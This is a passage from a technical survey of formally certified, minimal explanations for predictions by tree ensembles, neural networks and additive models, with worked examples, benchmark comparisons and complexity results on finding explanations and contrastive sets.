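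The 2026 paper extends the optimisation approach to forests that average probabilities, as scikit-learn's do. With 50 trees per class, the approach found each minimal explanation within a minute, while the SMT encoding reached the five-minute time limit on several predictions. For contrastive sets, the SMT encoding was competitive on small two-class models but again slower on larger ones. Across all three kinds of ensemble, one explanation or contrastive set took less than 30 seconds on average on every data set, and most predictions took less than five seconds. All the experiments ran on a dual-core laptop. Izza and colleagues also report that their programs were faster than Anchors on these ensembles, so the guarantee takes no extra time here. They left out PyXAI, another explainer for tree models, because its explanations had contained errors in tests.

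The encoding for one-vote forests can also be used to check the whole model for whether two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race or gender, could get different decisions. The program puts two copies of the forest into one formula, gives both the same unprotected features and requires their classes to differ. If there is no solution, the unprotected features are sufficient to determine the class of every possible input. Izza and colleagues ran this check on forests for four data sets, each in less than half a second. The forests for census income, COMPAS and a data set on public-sector employment failed. The forest for German credit passed, but this may mean little. Its accuracy was 70.0%, which a model that approves everyone would match, because about 70% of the applicants in that data set are good risks.

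### How far the method reaches

Izza and colleagues recommend their approach for ensembles with up to 100 trees per class, each at most six levels deep. They expect the encoding to become intractable with any solver at a depth of eight to ten. Each leaf adds a path to the formula, and the maximum number of leaves per tree grows from 64 at depth six to 1,024 at depth ten.

They describe the recommended range as the standard configuration for most learning programs. This is true of XGBoost, the program they used for boosted trees, which limits trees to six levels by default. Scikit-learn, however, sets no depth limit for random forests by default, and its trees often grow much deeper. Their own forests had between three and six levels. They tried between 30 and 200 trees and found that more than 100 did not improve accuracy, but they report no such comparison for deeper trees. Someone who trains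 a new forest can limit its depth and check how much accuracy is lost, but an existing forest may be too deep to explain this way.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (January 2026) uses a form of logic programming in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver returns the sets of facts that meet them. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) replace the trees with a collection of if-then rules, which has a simpler structure, and combine a SAT solver with constraints on weighted sums to determine the winning class. On tables and images, they report a significant advantage over the MaxSAT approach for tree ensembles. Because the two approaches explain different models, only a developer who can still choose the model can benefit.

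## Computing explanations for neural networks

The deletion algorithm works unchanged for neural networks, but the sufficiency check at each step is much harder. In most networks nearly every feature influences nearly every score, so a program can't follow a few branches or add up separate losses. It has to use a verifier, and the choice of verifier largely determines how long the search takes and how short the explanation gets.

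### From a set of features to a verifier query

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0. The last layer gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

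To check whether a set X is sufficient, the program asks the verifier for a counterexample, meaning an input x that meets all of these conditions:

- xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X;
- every freed feature stays within its permitted range, which for a distance-restricted explanation under the maximum norm runs from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε;
- some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

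If the verifier proves that no such input exists, X is sufficient. With ten classes, this usually takes nine queries, one for each of the other classes. Answering these queries is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

An exact verifier, also called complete, always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. It relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron has only two modes. It is either on and passes its total along, or off and outputs 0. Once the mode of every neuron is known, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote these modes as constraints for a MILP solver. For a neuron that computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), the constraints are

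2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then y = 0; if z = 0 then s = 0

Here y is the neuron's output, s is the amount by which the total falls below zero, and z is a yes/no variable that is 1 when the neuron is off. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the total is −2, and the only solution is y = 0 and s = 2. A network with 20 neurons has about a million on/off combinations, and one with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹. Solvers rule out most of these many at a time, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

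### Bounds instead of exact answers

A faster kind of verifier computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and compares the ranges of the final scores. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a toy network that has three features, three hidden neurons and two classes. Each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and all the weights are positive. The input to be explained, (0, 1, 1), scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2.

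Suppose features 2 and 3 are fixed at 1 and feature 1 is free. The first hidden neuron has weights 2, 2 and 1, so its output lies between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The second neuron also ranges from 3 to 5, and the third from 6 to 7. The score for class 1 weights the three neurons by 2, 1 and 1, so it is at least 2 × 3 + 3 + 6 = 15 and at most 2 × 5 + 5 + 7 = 22. The same calculation for class 2 gives a range of [46, 55]. The lowest possible score for class 2 is above the highest for class 1, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

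This method, called interval bound propagation, takes little more time than running the network twice, but it can fail to prove a true claim. If all three features are free, the score ranges are [0, 22] for class 1 and [10, 55] for class 2. They overlap, so the check fails, even though the network predicts class 2 for every permitted input. With all features at 0, the scores are 0 and 10, and raising any feature adds at least as much to class 2's score as to class 1's. The ranges overlap because the method compares class 1's highest score, where all features are 1, with class 2's lowest, where all are 0, although no single input produces both.

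Better methods record how each score depends on the features. LiRPA (linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis) bounds the output of every neuron between two linear functions of the input. The verifier can then bound the difference between two scores directly, so shared influences cancel out. For the toy network, this proves that the prediction is class 2 even with no features fixed. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, runs well on graphics processors.

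Linear bounds lose precision at every neuron that could be either on or off. If a neuron's total can be anything from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line that stays above its ReLU runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. At a total of 0, the line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The deletion algorithm's explanation is sufficient even when some proofs fail, because the algorithm frees a feature only after a successful proof and otherwise leaves it fixed. However, the explanation may then include unnecessary features. In the toy network, the algorithm with interval bounds returns {3}, which Bassan and colleagues present as a minimal explanation, although the empty set is sufficient. A timeout can also leave an unnecessary feature fixed. A claim that an explanation is minimal is therefore relative to what the verifier could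 prove, unless the verifier is exact and finished every query.

### The first exact explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their exact method on networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They used twelve tabular data sets with 9 to 32 features and let each feature left out of an explanation take any value. The MILP solver found minimal explanations in less than a second on average for every data set, and was faster on average than the best SMT solver on all but two. The explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, and for some inputs no feature could be dropped.

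Smallest explanations took longer to find and were only slightly shorter. For a hepatitis data set with 19 features, the average size fell from 11.4 to 9.4, while the average time rose from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds. On three of the twelve data sets, the program couldn't find smallest explanations for all the inputs within the limit of 30 minutes per data set.

Images were much harder. The researchers trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. A minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the 784 pixels. The solvers found no smallest explanations within an hour. The program freed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so it usually freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Such an explanation is correct, but a reader learns little about the digit from it. When the program freed the pixels far from the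 centre first, the pixels it kept were clustered around the digit.

Exact solvers can also produce a proof along with a yes or no. The tutorial *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Sharygina, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns this proof into a more general explanation. It uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. When two statements contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and contains only variables that appear in both. Here the first statement gives the input's feature values, and the second is that the network predicts another class. The interpolant describes a region around the input in which the predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same, so it serves the same purpose as an explanation with ranges.

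### VeriX and the order of the pixels

Most later work restricts the freed features to within a distance ε of their original values. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) argue that explanations which allow unlimited changes may be too coarse to be useful. Their program combines the distance restriction with the deletion algorithm and an off-the-shelf verifier. In their example, the input has nine features. The verifier proves that features 1, 2 and 3 can vary together without changing the prediction, so the program frees them. When the program also tries to free feature 4, the verifier finds a counterexample, so feature 4 stays fixed. Features 5 and 8 stay fixed for the same reason, and the explanation is {4, 5, 8}.

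For every feature that stays fixed, the verifier has already computed a counterexample in which changing that feature, together with the features freed earlier, leads to a different prediction. A user therefore gets one concrete reason for each feature in the explanation.

For an image of a handwritten 2, the VeriX explanation includes many black background pixels as well as the white stroke. The network's answer depends on those pixels staying black, because white pixels along the left side could turn the 2 into a 0, and white pixels in the middle could turn it into a 3. A method that highlights only conspicuous parts of the image would miss these background pixels.

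VeriX tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. To measure sensitivity, it sets each pixel to 0 or inverts its brightness and records how much the network's confidence changes. This ordering ignores ε, even though the guarantee covers only changes up to ε. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with VeriX+, which lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. Pixels with the highest lower bounds come first, because changing them reduces the score least. VeriX+ can compute all these bounds in parallel.

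VeriX+ also frees pixels in batches, using a form of binary search. It checks whether it can free the first half of the pixels together. If so, it frees them and tries the second half. If a batch fails, it splits the batch and continues with the parts. For an image with 1,024 pixels where only the last one in the order has to stay fixed, this search takes 20 checks instead of the 1,024 needed to go one by one. In the worst case, when every pixel belongs to the explanation, it takes about one and a half times as many checks as going one by one. Batching doesn't change the explanation as long as the verifier answers every query, because the order stays the same.

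VeriX+ also checks the class with the second-highest score first, because a counterexample is most likely there, and skips the other rival classes as soon as it finds one. Together, these changes made explanations up to 38% smaller on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset and cut the time needed to compute them by up to 90% on MNIST. Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding conflicting constraints. Their version tends to produce smaller explanations than binary search but takes longer.

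### Reducing the network first

VeriX+ reduces the number of checks, but each one still involves the whole network. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each check needs by merging neurons that behave alike. In a network with sigmoid neurons, for example, many may output values close to 1 for every input the check covers, and a single neuron can replace them. The reduced network outputs a range for each score, wide enough to contain the original network's score for every one of those inputs.

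This is why an explanation that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original. If the predicted class's lowest possible score in the reduced network is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the original network also predicts that class. A failed check doesn't show that the explanation is insufficient for the original, because the score ranges may overlap only as a result of the merging. An explanation can therefore be minimal for the reduced network but contain features that are unnecessary for the original.

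The toy network shows both effects. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the hidden neurons have the ranges [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7]. A merged neuron gets the range [3, 7], which covers all three, and the sum of their weights. For class 1 the weights add up to 4, so the score lies between 12 and 28. (Bassan and colleagues simplified the merging for this example. The actual method bounds the error more carefully.)

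| Hidden neurons | Features fixed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all separate | 2 and 3 | [15, 22] | [46, 55] | yes |
| all merged | 2 and 3 | [12, 28] | [31, 59] | yes |
| all merged | 3 | [4, 28] | [17, 59] | no |
| first two merged | 3 | [8, 22] | [37, 55] | yes |

The fully merged network needs features 2 and 3, but splitting off one neuron is enough to show that feature 2 can be freed.

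The algorithm does this splitting automatically, in a process called refinement. It first tries to free a feature using a heavily reduced network. If the proof fails, it runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original network also changes its answer, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the merging caused the counterexample, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. If the verifier settles every query, the algorithm produces the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm.

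Compared with checking the original network throughout, this cut the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the ordinary search still had 409 of the 784 pixels fixed, while the new method had 204. The new method also did better than any single level of reduction, the best of which kept 50% of the neurons and left 286 pixels fixed in the same time. Networks reduced to 10% of their neurons left 507 because their ranges were too wide, and those reduced to 90% left 373 because each check took too long.

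### FAME: freeing many features with one calculation

All these methods go through the features in some order, and a good order puts the unimportant ones first. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that this is circular, because the user wants an explanation in order to learn which features are unimportant. They also note that Marabou, the exact verifier in VeriX+, can't use graphics processors. Their method, formal abstract minimal explanations (FAME), computes bounds for all the features at once and uses them to choose which features to free.

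Features that can each be freed alone cannot always be freed together, so a program cannot simply test every feature separately and free all those that pass. Under the loan rule, the bank can ignore the income of the applicant with all four features if everything else stays fixed, because she has savings and a guarantor. It can also ignore her savings if everything else stays fixed, because she has an income. But if both can change, she may lose both, and the rule declines her. Separate tests can still identify features that must stay fixed. If changing one feature alone can alter the class, that feature has to stay fixed however many others are free. A program can therefore look for such features in parallel, using quick searches for adversarial examples, and fix them all at once.

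To free several features together, FAME needs a bound on their combined effect. For each rival class i, LiRPA provides a linear function that is never smaller than the rival's lead over the predicted class. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the explained input, which is negative if the predicted class is safely ahead. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that a permitted change in feature j can add to it. For a set A of features to free, the batch certificate is

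Φ(A) = maxᵢ ( bᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ )

where the sum runs over the features j in A. If Φ(A) is at most 0, no rival can overtake the predicted class, and the program can free all of A together. This is the slack calculation for linear classifiers, applied to a linear bound on the network. Interactions between features can't invalidate it, because the bound already holds for every combination of their values.

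The program then looks for the largest set A that passes. Each rival class has a budget of −bᵢ, and each freed feature uses up part of every budget. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. With two classes there is only one budget, and freeing the cheapest features first gives the best result. With more classes the problem is NP-hard. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rivals:

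| | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| Feature 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

At each step, a greedy version of FAME frees the feature whose largest share is smallest. Here it frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which bring the two totals to 5 and 11. Feature 2 stays fixed because freeing it would raise the first total to 12, above its budget of 10. In a single round on real networks, the greedy choice left six to nine more features fixed on average than an exact MILP solution, but took about a tenth of the time.

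The certificate depends on the linear bounds, which are loose when they have to cover inputs in which all the pixels may change at once. In bad cases, bᵢ is positive even for the explained input, and the program can't free anything. FAME therefore uses a smaller domain, in which at most m pixels may change. This gives tighter bounds and is safe as long as FAME frees no more than m pixels. Once it has freed a set A, it computes new bounds for a domain in which the pixels in A and at most m others may change. It tries different values of m, frees the largest set it finds, and repeats until it finds nothing more to free. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels with the same kind of bounds, without Marabou.

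The resulting explanation is sufficient, and no other single pixel can be proved free using these bounds. An exact verifier might still free more pixels, so FAME can pass its explanation to VeriX+ for a final search.

### What FAME gained

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on four networks that the developers of VeriX+ had trained. They used ε = 0.05 for MNIST and ε = 0.01 for GTSRB, and averaged over those of 100 images whose class could change within ε. "FC" stands for a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from the entire previous layer. "CNN" stands for a convolutional network, in which neurons look at small patches of the image. The table gives the average number of fixed features and the average time, with the greedy version of FAME:

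| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280, 13.9 s | 448, 0.4 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160, 56.7 s | 190, 0.5 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313, 56.2 s | 243, 1.0 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338, 185 s | 379, 1.4 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. On GTSRB-CNN it took 7.4 seconds instead of 185 and still returned a smaller set, which is possible because VeriX+ explanations are minimal but not necessarily the smallest. Adding the final search with VeriX+ raised FAME's time to 138 seconds without shortening the average explanation, so the search mainly confirmed that the set was already minimal.

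Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations", but on GTSRB-FC its refined explanations averaged 333 features, compared with 313 for VeriX+. After a single round on the same network, FAME's explanations averaged only 243 features. Further rounds should free more features and make the explanations smaller, and the paper doesn't explain why the refined ones are larger. The averages may cover different images.

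All four networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have 20 hidden neurons, and GTSRB-CNN has about 1,100. GTSRB-CNN classifies only the ten most common of the 43 kinds of traffic sign, with 90.3% accuracy.

An appendix describes a harder test on ResNet-2B, a residual network (one where some connections skip layers) from a competition for verifiers. It classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and more than 4,000 neurons. With ε = 2/255, VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

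According to the appendix, the complete procedure, which adds a final test of single pixels, freed an average of 241 pixels "across the full dataset". The extra test can't undo earlier proofs, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images. By either average, more than half of the pixels stayed fixed. These explanations are certified as sufficient, but nobody knows how far they are from minimal. Boumazouza and colleagues expect tighter bounds to help.

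### Networks that are easier to explain

A developer who hasn't trained the network yet has another option. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β is a constant. With two classes, the model predicts the positive one if the score is at least 0. Each fᵢ can have any shape, so the model is much more flexible than a linear one, but the features still can't interact.

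*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find smallest explanations. As in a linear model, the losses from freed features add up, so freeing the features with the smallest losses first gives a smallest explanation. But here no weight directly gives a feature's maximum loss, so a verifier has to find the lowest point of each fᵢ.

The program needs only the order of the losses, not their exact sizes. Suppose the verifier has shown that freeing each of three features could lower the score by 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 to 0.7, and 1.0 to 1.4 points respectively. These ranges don't overlap, so the order is certain and the program can stop narrowing them. If the applicant's score is 2 points above the threshold, the first two features are safe to free. Freeing all three could lower the score by anything from 1.6 to 2.3 points, so the program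 has to send a query about the whole model. With the features in order, it can find the cutoff by binary search, which takes about five such queries for 30 features. The small networks can be analysed in parallel, and each has only one input.

The comparison used the ordinary deletion algorithm, once with the features in their original order and once in order of sensitivity:

| Data set | New method: size, time | Original order: size, time | By sensitivity: size, time |
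|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0, 36 s | 16.6, 635 s | 16.3, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8, 133 s | 12.4, 474 s | 3.8, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home equity loans) | 5.6, 318 s | 15.6, 146 s | 9.5, 250 s |

The new method gives a stronger guarantee and was also much faster on two of the three data sets. It was the slowest on FICO HELOC because it must establish an order before it can free anything.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ, which means evaluating it at many points. Bassan and colleagues tested how reliable this is by replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations then took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them for the credit data and 25% for FICO HELOC. Such an explanation can be wrong because the samples miss a narrow dip in fᵢ between two points.

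Ruling out interactions is a serious restriction, since the effect of a person's debt may well depend on their income. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose components can each use several features. It proves that finding a smallest explanation for these models is as hard as for neural networks in general, even if every component uses only a small, constant number of features. Under standard assumptions, finding one takes exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case.

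They offer two ways around this result. One is to limit how the components overlap. The program merges all components connected through shared features, and if the resulting groups are small, it can treat each group as a single unit. The losses are then additive again, and a MILP solver can find a smallest explanation.

The other is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two components, one that uses features 1 and 2 and another that uses features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed, and feature 2 is free. If feature 2 is 0, the components output −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they output 3 and −2. The score is 1 in both cases, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. Strong sufficiency also covers the impossible case in which each component receives a different value of feature 2. The score could then be −4, so features 1 and 3 are not strongly sufficient. Every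 strongly sufficient set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may contain features that ordinary sufficiency doesn't require.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular data sets with components of up to two features and ε = 0.1. These are some of the results for models with limited overlap, with sizes as a percentage of all features:

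| Data set | New method | Deletion, original order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 19.5%, 867 s | 25.7%, 1,070 s | 23.7%, 1,090 s |
| California housing | 15.7%, 50 s | 16.9%, 10 s | 15.8%, 10 s |
| COMPAS | 19.7%, 40 s | 31.5%, 1,334 s | 23.7%, 168 s |
| Diabetes | 8.8%, 69 s | 11.6%, 79 s | 9.7%, 59 s |
| German credit | 31.3%, 216 s | 66.3%, 3,064 s | 54.8%, 1,620 s |
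| FICO HELOC | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |

The new method found the shortest explanations on all nine data sets and was the fastest on seven. With strong sufficiency, on models that included every pair of features, it was the fastest on eight but found the shortest explanations on only four. In that experiment, the deletion algorithm averaged almost exactly an hour on FICO HELOC, which suggests that many runs hit a time limit before freeing every feature they could. That would make the new method's explanations look better by comparison.

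More complex interactions improved accuracy slightly but made the search harder. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with components of two features to 93.0% with components of four. The program explained every prediction when components had two or three features, but had much more difficulty with four.

Networks can also be trained to explain their own predictions. In 2025 Shahaf Bassan, Ron Eliav and Shlomit Gur trained networks to output a small subset of features along with each prediction. Training rewards subsets that preserve the prediction, but this doesn't guarantee that the subset for a new input is sufficient. A verifier has to check it, as with a set that Anchors proposes, whereas the methods for additive models provide a proof with every explanation. If the subset is sufficient, one check is enough to certify that, but not to show that the subset is minimal.

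### The largest networks so far

ResNet-2B appears to be the largest network on which anyone has certified explanations for single predictions, and the guarantee covers only changes of less than 1% of the brightness scale. The largest networks on which explanations have also been proved minimal with an exact verifier are ones like GTSRB-CNN, which has about a thousand neurons. All of these networks are far smaller than large language models, which have billions of weights.

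Language models pose two problems besides size. First, exact verifiers like the one VeriX+ uses require piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply computed values together, so these verifiers don't directly apply. Second, someone has to decide which words a freed word can change to. If ten words can each be any of 50,000 vocabulary entries, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts, most of them nonsense. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method for classifiers that label texts as positive or negative. It lets each freed word change only to one of its closest neighbours, the words that the model represents most similarly.

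No one seems to have published a certified sufficient explanation for a prediction by a large language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead uses solvers to check claims about circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers extract because they seem to perform a particular task. A solver can prove that a circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program for every input in a stated domain, or that irrelevant changes to the input don't affect its decision. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic description of it, so the proof applies directly only to the description. The paper states that it does not verify arbitrary language models end to end. A proof about a circuit doesn't establish which words in a prompt were enough for the full model's answer, because the rest of the model can influence that answer.

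## Choosing among many explanations and finding short ones

The deletion algorithm returns one minimal explanation, and the order of the features determines which one. The loan applicant with all four features has only two, but other predictions have hundreds of thousands. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over 21 yes/no features and answers "yes" if at least 11 of them are true. When all 21 are true, any 11 of them are sufficient, because they form a majority whatever the others do. Ten are never sufficient, because the other eleven could all be false. Every set of 11 features is therefore a minimal explanation, and the number of such sets is

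21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

The vote treats all features alike, and each one appears in 184,756 of the explanations, so someone who sees only one explanation may wrongly think that the ten features missing from it mattered less. Cooper and Amgoud use coverage to discard superfluous explanations, but that doesn't narrow the choice here either, because each explanation covers 1,024 inputs and none covers everything that another one does.

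### Contrastive sets and hitting sets

A set Y of features is contrastive if a change in those features alone can alter the class:

for some x in F: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

A contrastive set is minimal if no smaller part of it is contrastive. The loan applicant has three minimal contrastive sets. The bank declines her if she loses her clean record ({A}), both her income and her savings ({I, S}), or both her income and her guarantor ({I, G}). If she loses only her savings and her guarantor, the bank still approves her, because her income is enough.

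By this definition, Y is contrastive exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. A sufficient set X must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive set Y. Otherwise, X would lie entirely within the features outside Y, and no part of an insufficient set is sufficient. Conversely, if X shares a feature with every contrastive set, the features outside X are not contrastive, so X is sufficient.

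A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets. For the applicant, a hitting set must contain A, because {A} is one of the contrastive sets. It must also contain either I, which is in both of the other sets, or S and G together. The minimal explanations are thus {A, I} and {A, S, G}. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of these two explanations are the contrastive sets {A}, {I, S} and {I, G}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* by applying Raymond Reiter's theory of fault diagnosis from the 1980s.

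A contrastive set guarantees only that some change to its features alters the class. In Darwiche's example, a small decision tree predicts that Lara, an overweight patient with diabetes and blood type A, has a certain disease. Her weight and blood type form a contrastive set. The prediction would change if she were underweight with blood type O, but not if she were underweight with blood type AB. This problem doesn't arise for minimal sets of yes/no features, because the only way to change all the features in the set is to flip each one.

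The duality also concerns a change to any other class, not to a particular one. Suppose a lender can decline an applicant, grant a small loan or grant a large one, and someone with a small loan asks what would have got her a large one. Darwiche merges "decline" and "small loan" into one class. A contrastive set for the merged classifier always leads to a large loan, and the duality holds again. The corresponding minimal explanations show what was enough to keep her from a large loan.

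One of the two collections can be much shorter than the other. Suppose a rule requires at least one document from each of ten pairs, and an applicant has submitted all twenty. She has ten minimal contrastive sets, one per pair, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations, because each explanation consists of one document from every pair. The ten contrastive sets contain the same information as the 1,024 explanations.

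### Listing every explanation

To list all the explanations for a prediction, most programs use a version of MARCO, an algorithm for finding contradictions in sets of constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Find a minimal set of features that hits every contrastive set found so far and doesn't contain any explanation found so far. If there is no such set, stop.
2. Check whether this candidate is sufficient.
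3. If it is, report it as a minimal explanation and go back to step 1.
4. If it isn't, the solver returns a counterexample in which some of the free features have changed. Reduce these features to a minimal contrastive set, report it, and go back to step 1.

For the loan applicant, the algorithm can run like this:

| Round | Candidate | Sufficient? | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no features | no | contrastive set {A} |
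| 2 | {A} | no | contrastive set {I, S} |
| 3 | {A, I} | yes | explanation {A, I} |
| 4 | {A, S} | no | contrastive set {I, G} |
| 5 | {A, S, G} | yes | explanation {A, S, G} |
| 6 | none left | | |

A sufficient candidate is always minimal. Any smaller sufficient set inside it would also hit all the contrastive sets found so far, so step 1 would not have accepted the larger one. The algorithm stops in round 6 because every set that hits {A}, {I, S} and {I, G} contains one of the two explanations.

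Each round except the last reports a new explanation or contrastive set, so the number of rounds is one more than the number of explanations and contrastive sets combined. In the majority vote, the minimal contrastive sets are also all the sets of 11 features, so a complete list takes 705,433 rounds. A user can stop early, and everything reported up to that point is correct, but the program can't determine how many explanations are missing.

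Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no method that lists minimal explanations without also finding contrastive sets. A single contrastive set is easier to find than a single minimal explanation. In the worst case, finding a contrastive set takes a number of solver calls that grows logarithmically with the number of features, while finding a minimal explanation takes about one call per feature.

They tested the algorithm on boosted trees with 50 trees per class, each three levels deep, and listed every explanation for every input in six data sets. The averages per prediction were:

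| Data set | Minimal explanations | Minimal contrastive sets | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 s |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 s |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 s |
| COMPAS | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 s |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 s |
| Spambase (ten words per email) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 s |

They reasonably conclude that complete lists are practical for models of this size, although one prediction for German credit took more than three minutes. The table also shows how much a single explanation can leave out, since an average German credit applicant has about 59 explanations.

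For a decision tree, contrastive sets are much easier to list. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can find all the minimal ones in polynomial time. Marques-Silva (2022) describes the procedure in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. The program collects the same lists of differences as before, one for each leaf that predicts another class, and discards every list that contains all of another list.

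He applies this to the tic-tac-toe tree in which the path with five conditions had three redundant ones. Three leaves predict the other class, with the lists {bottom right}, {top right} and {top left, top right}. The third list contains the second, so he discards the third. This leaves {bottom right} and {top right} as the contrastive sets, and the only minimal explanation consists of those two squares.

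Once a program has the contrastive sets, it can compute all the explanations as hitting sets without consulting the tree again. The running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the combined size of the tree and the list of explanations, but that list can be very long.

### Why smallest explanations are harder to find

A user who doesn't want the whole list may ask for the shortest explanation on it. Complexity theorists measure how hard this is by studying a yes/no question, whether the prediction has a sufficient set of at most k features. For a decision tree, this question is in NP because a program can quickly check a proposed set by following the branches of the tree. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that the question is also NP-hard. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a network has a small group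 of nodes such that every node outside the group has an arrow coming from a node inside it. It converts each network into a decision tree and an input that has a short explanation exactly when the network has such a group.

For a neural network, checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is itself a hard problem, so the set is not a usable certificate. The question is whether there is a set of at most k features such that every input sharing their values gets the same class. Problems of this form, where a choice must work against every possible response, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma two p"). Equivalently, Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the program checking the certificate could consult an NP oracle. Computer scientists generally believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. The same paper proves that finding a smallest explanation for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard,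 even when the network has only a few layers. Bassan and colleagues point to similar hardness results for tree ensembles.

Smallest contrastive sets are easier to find in both cases. Finding one takes polynomial time for a decision tree and is NP-hard for a neural network. The second layer disappears because a single changed input with a different prediction proves that a set is contrastive.

These results rule out polynomial-time methods unless P equals NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. If P did equal NP, Σ₂ᵖ would also collapse to P, and even smallest explanations for neural networks would take only polynomial time. NP-hardness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. That requires a stronger assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026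 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation by a Claude model in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Any lower bound for explanations that rests on the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported, but the NP-hardness and Σ₂ᵖ-hardness results still hold.

### The hitting-set algorithm

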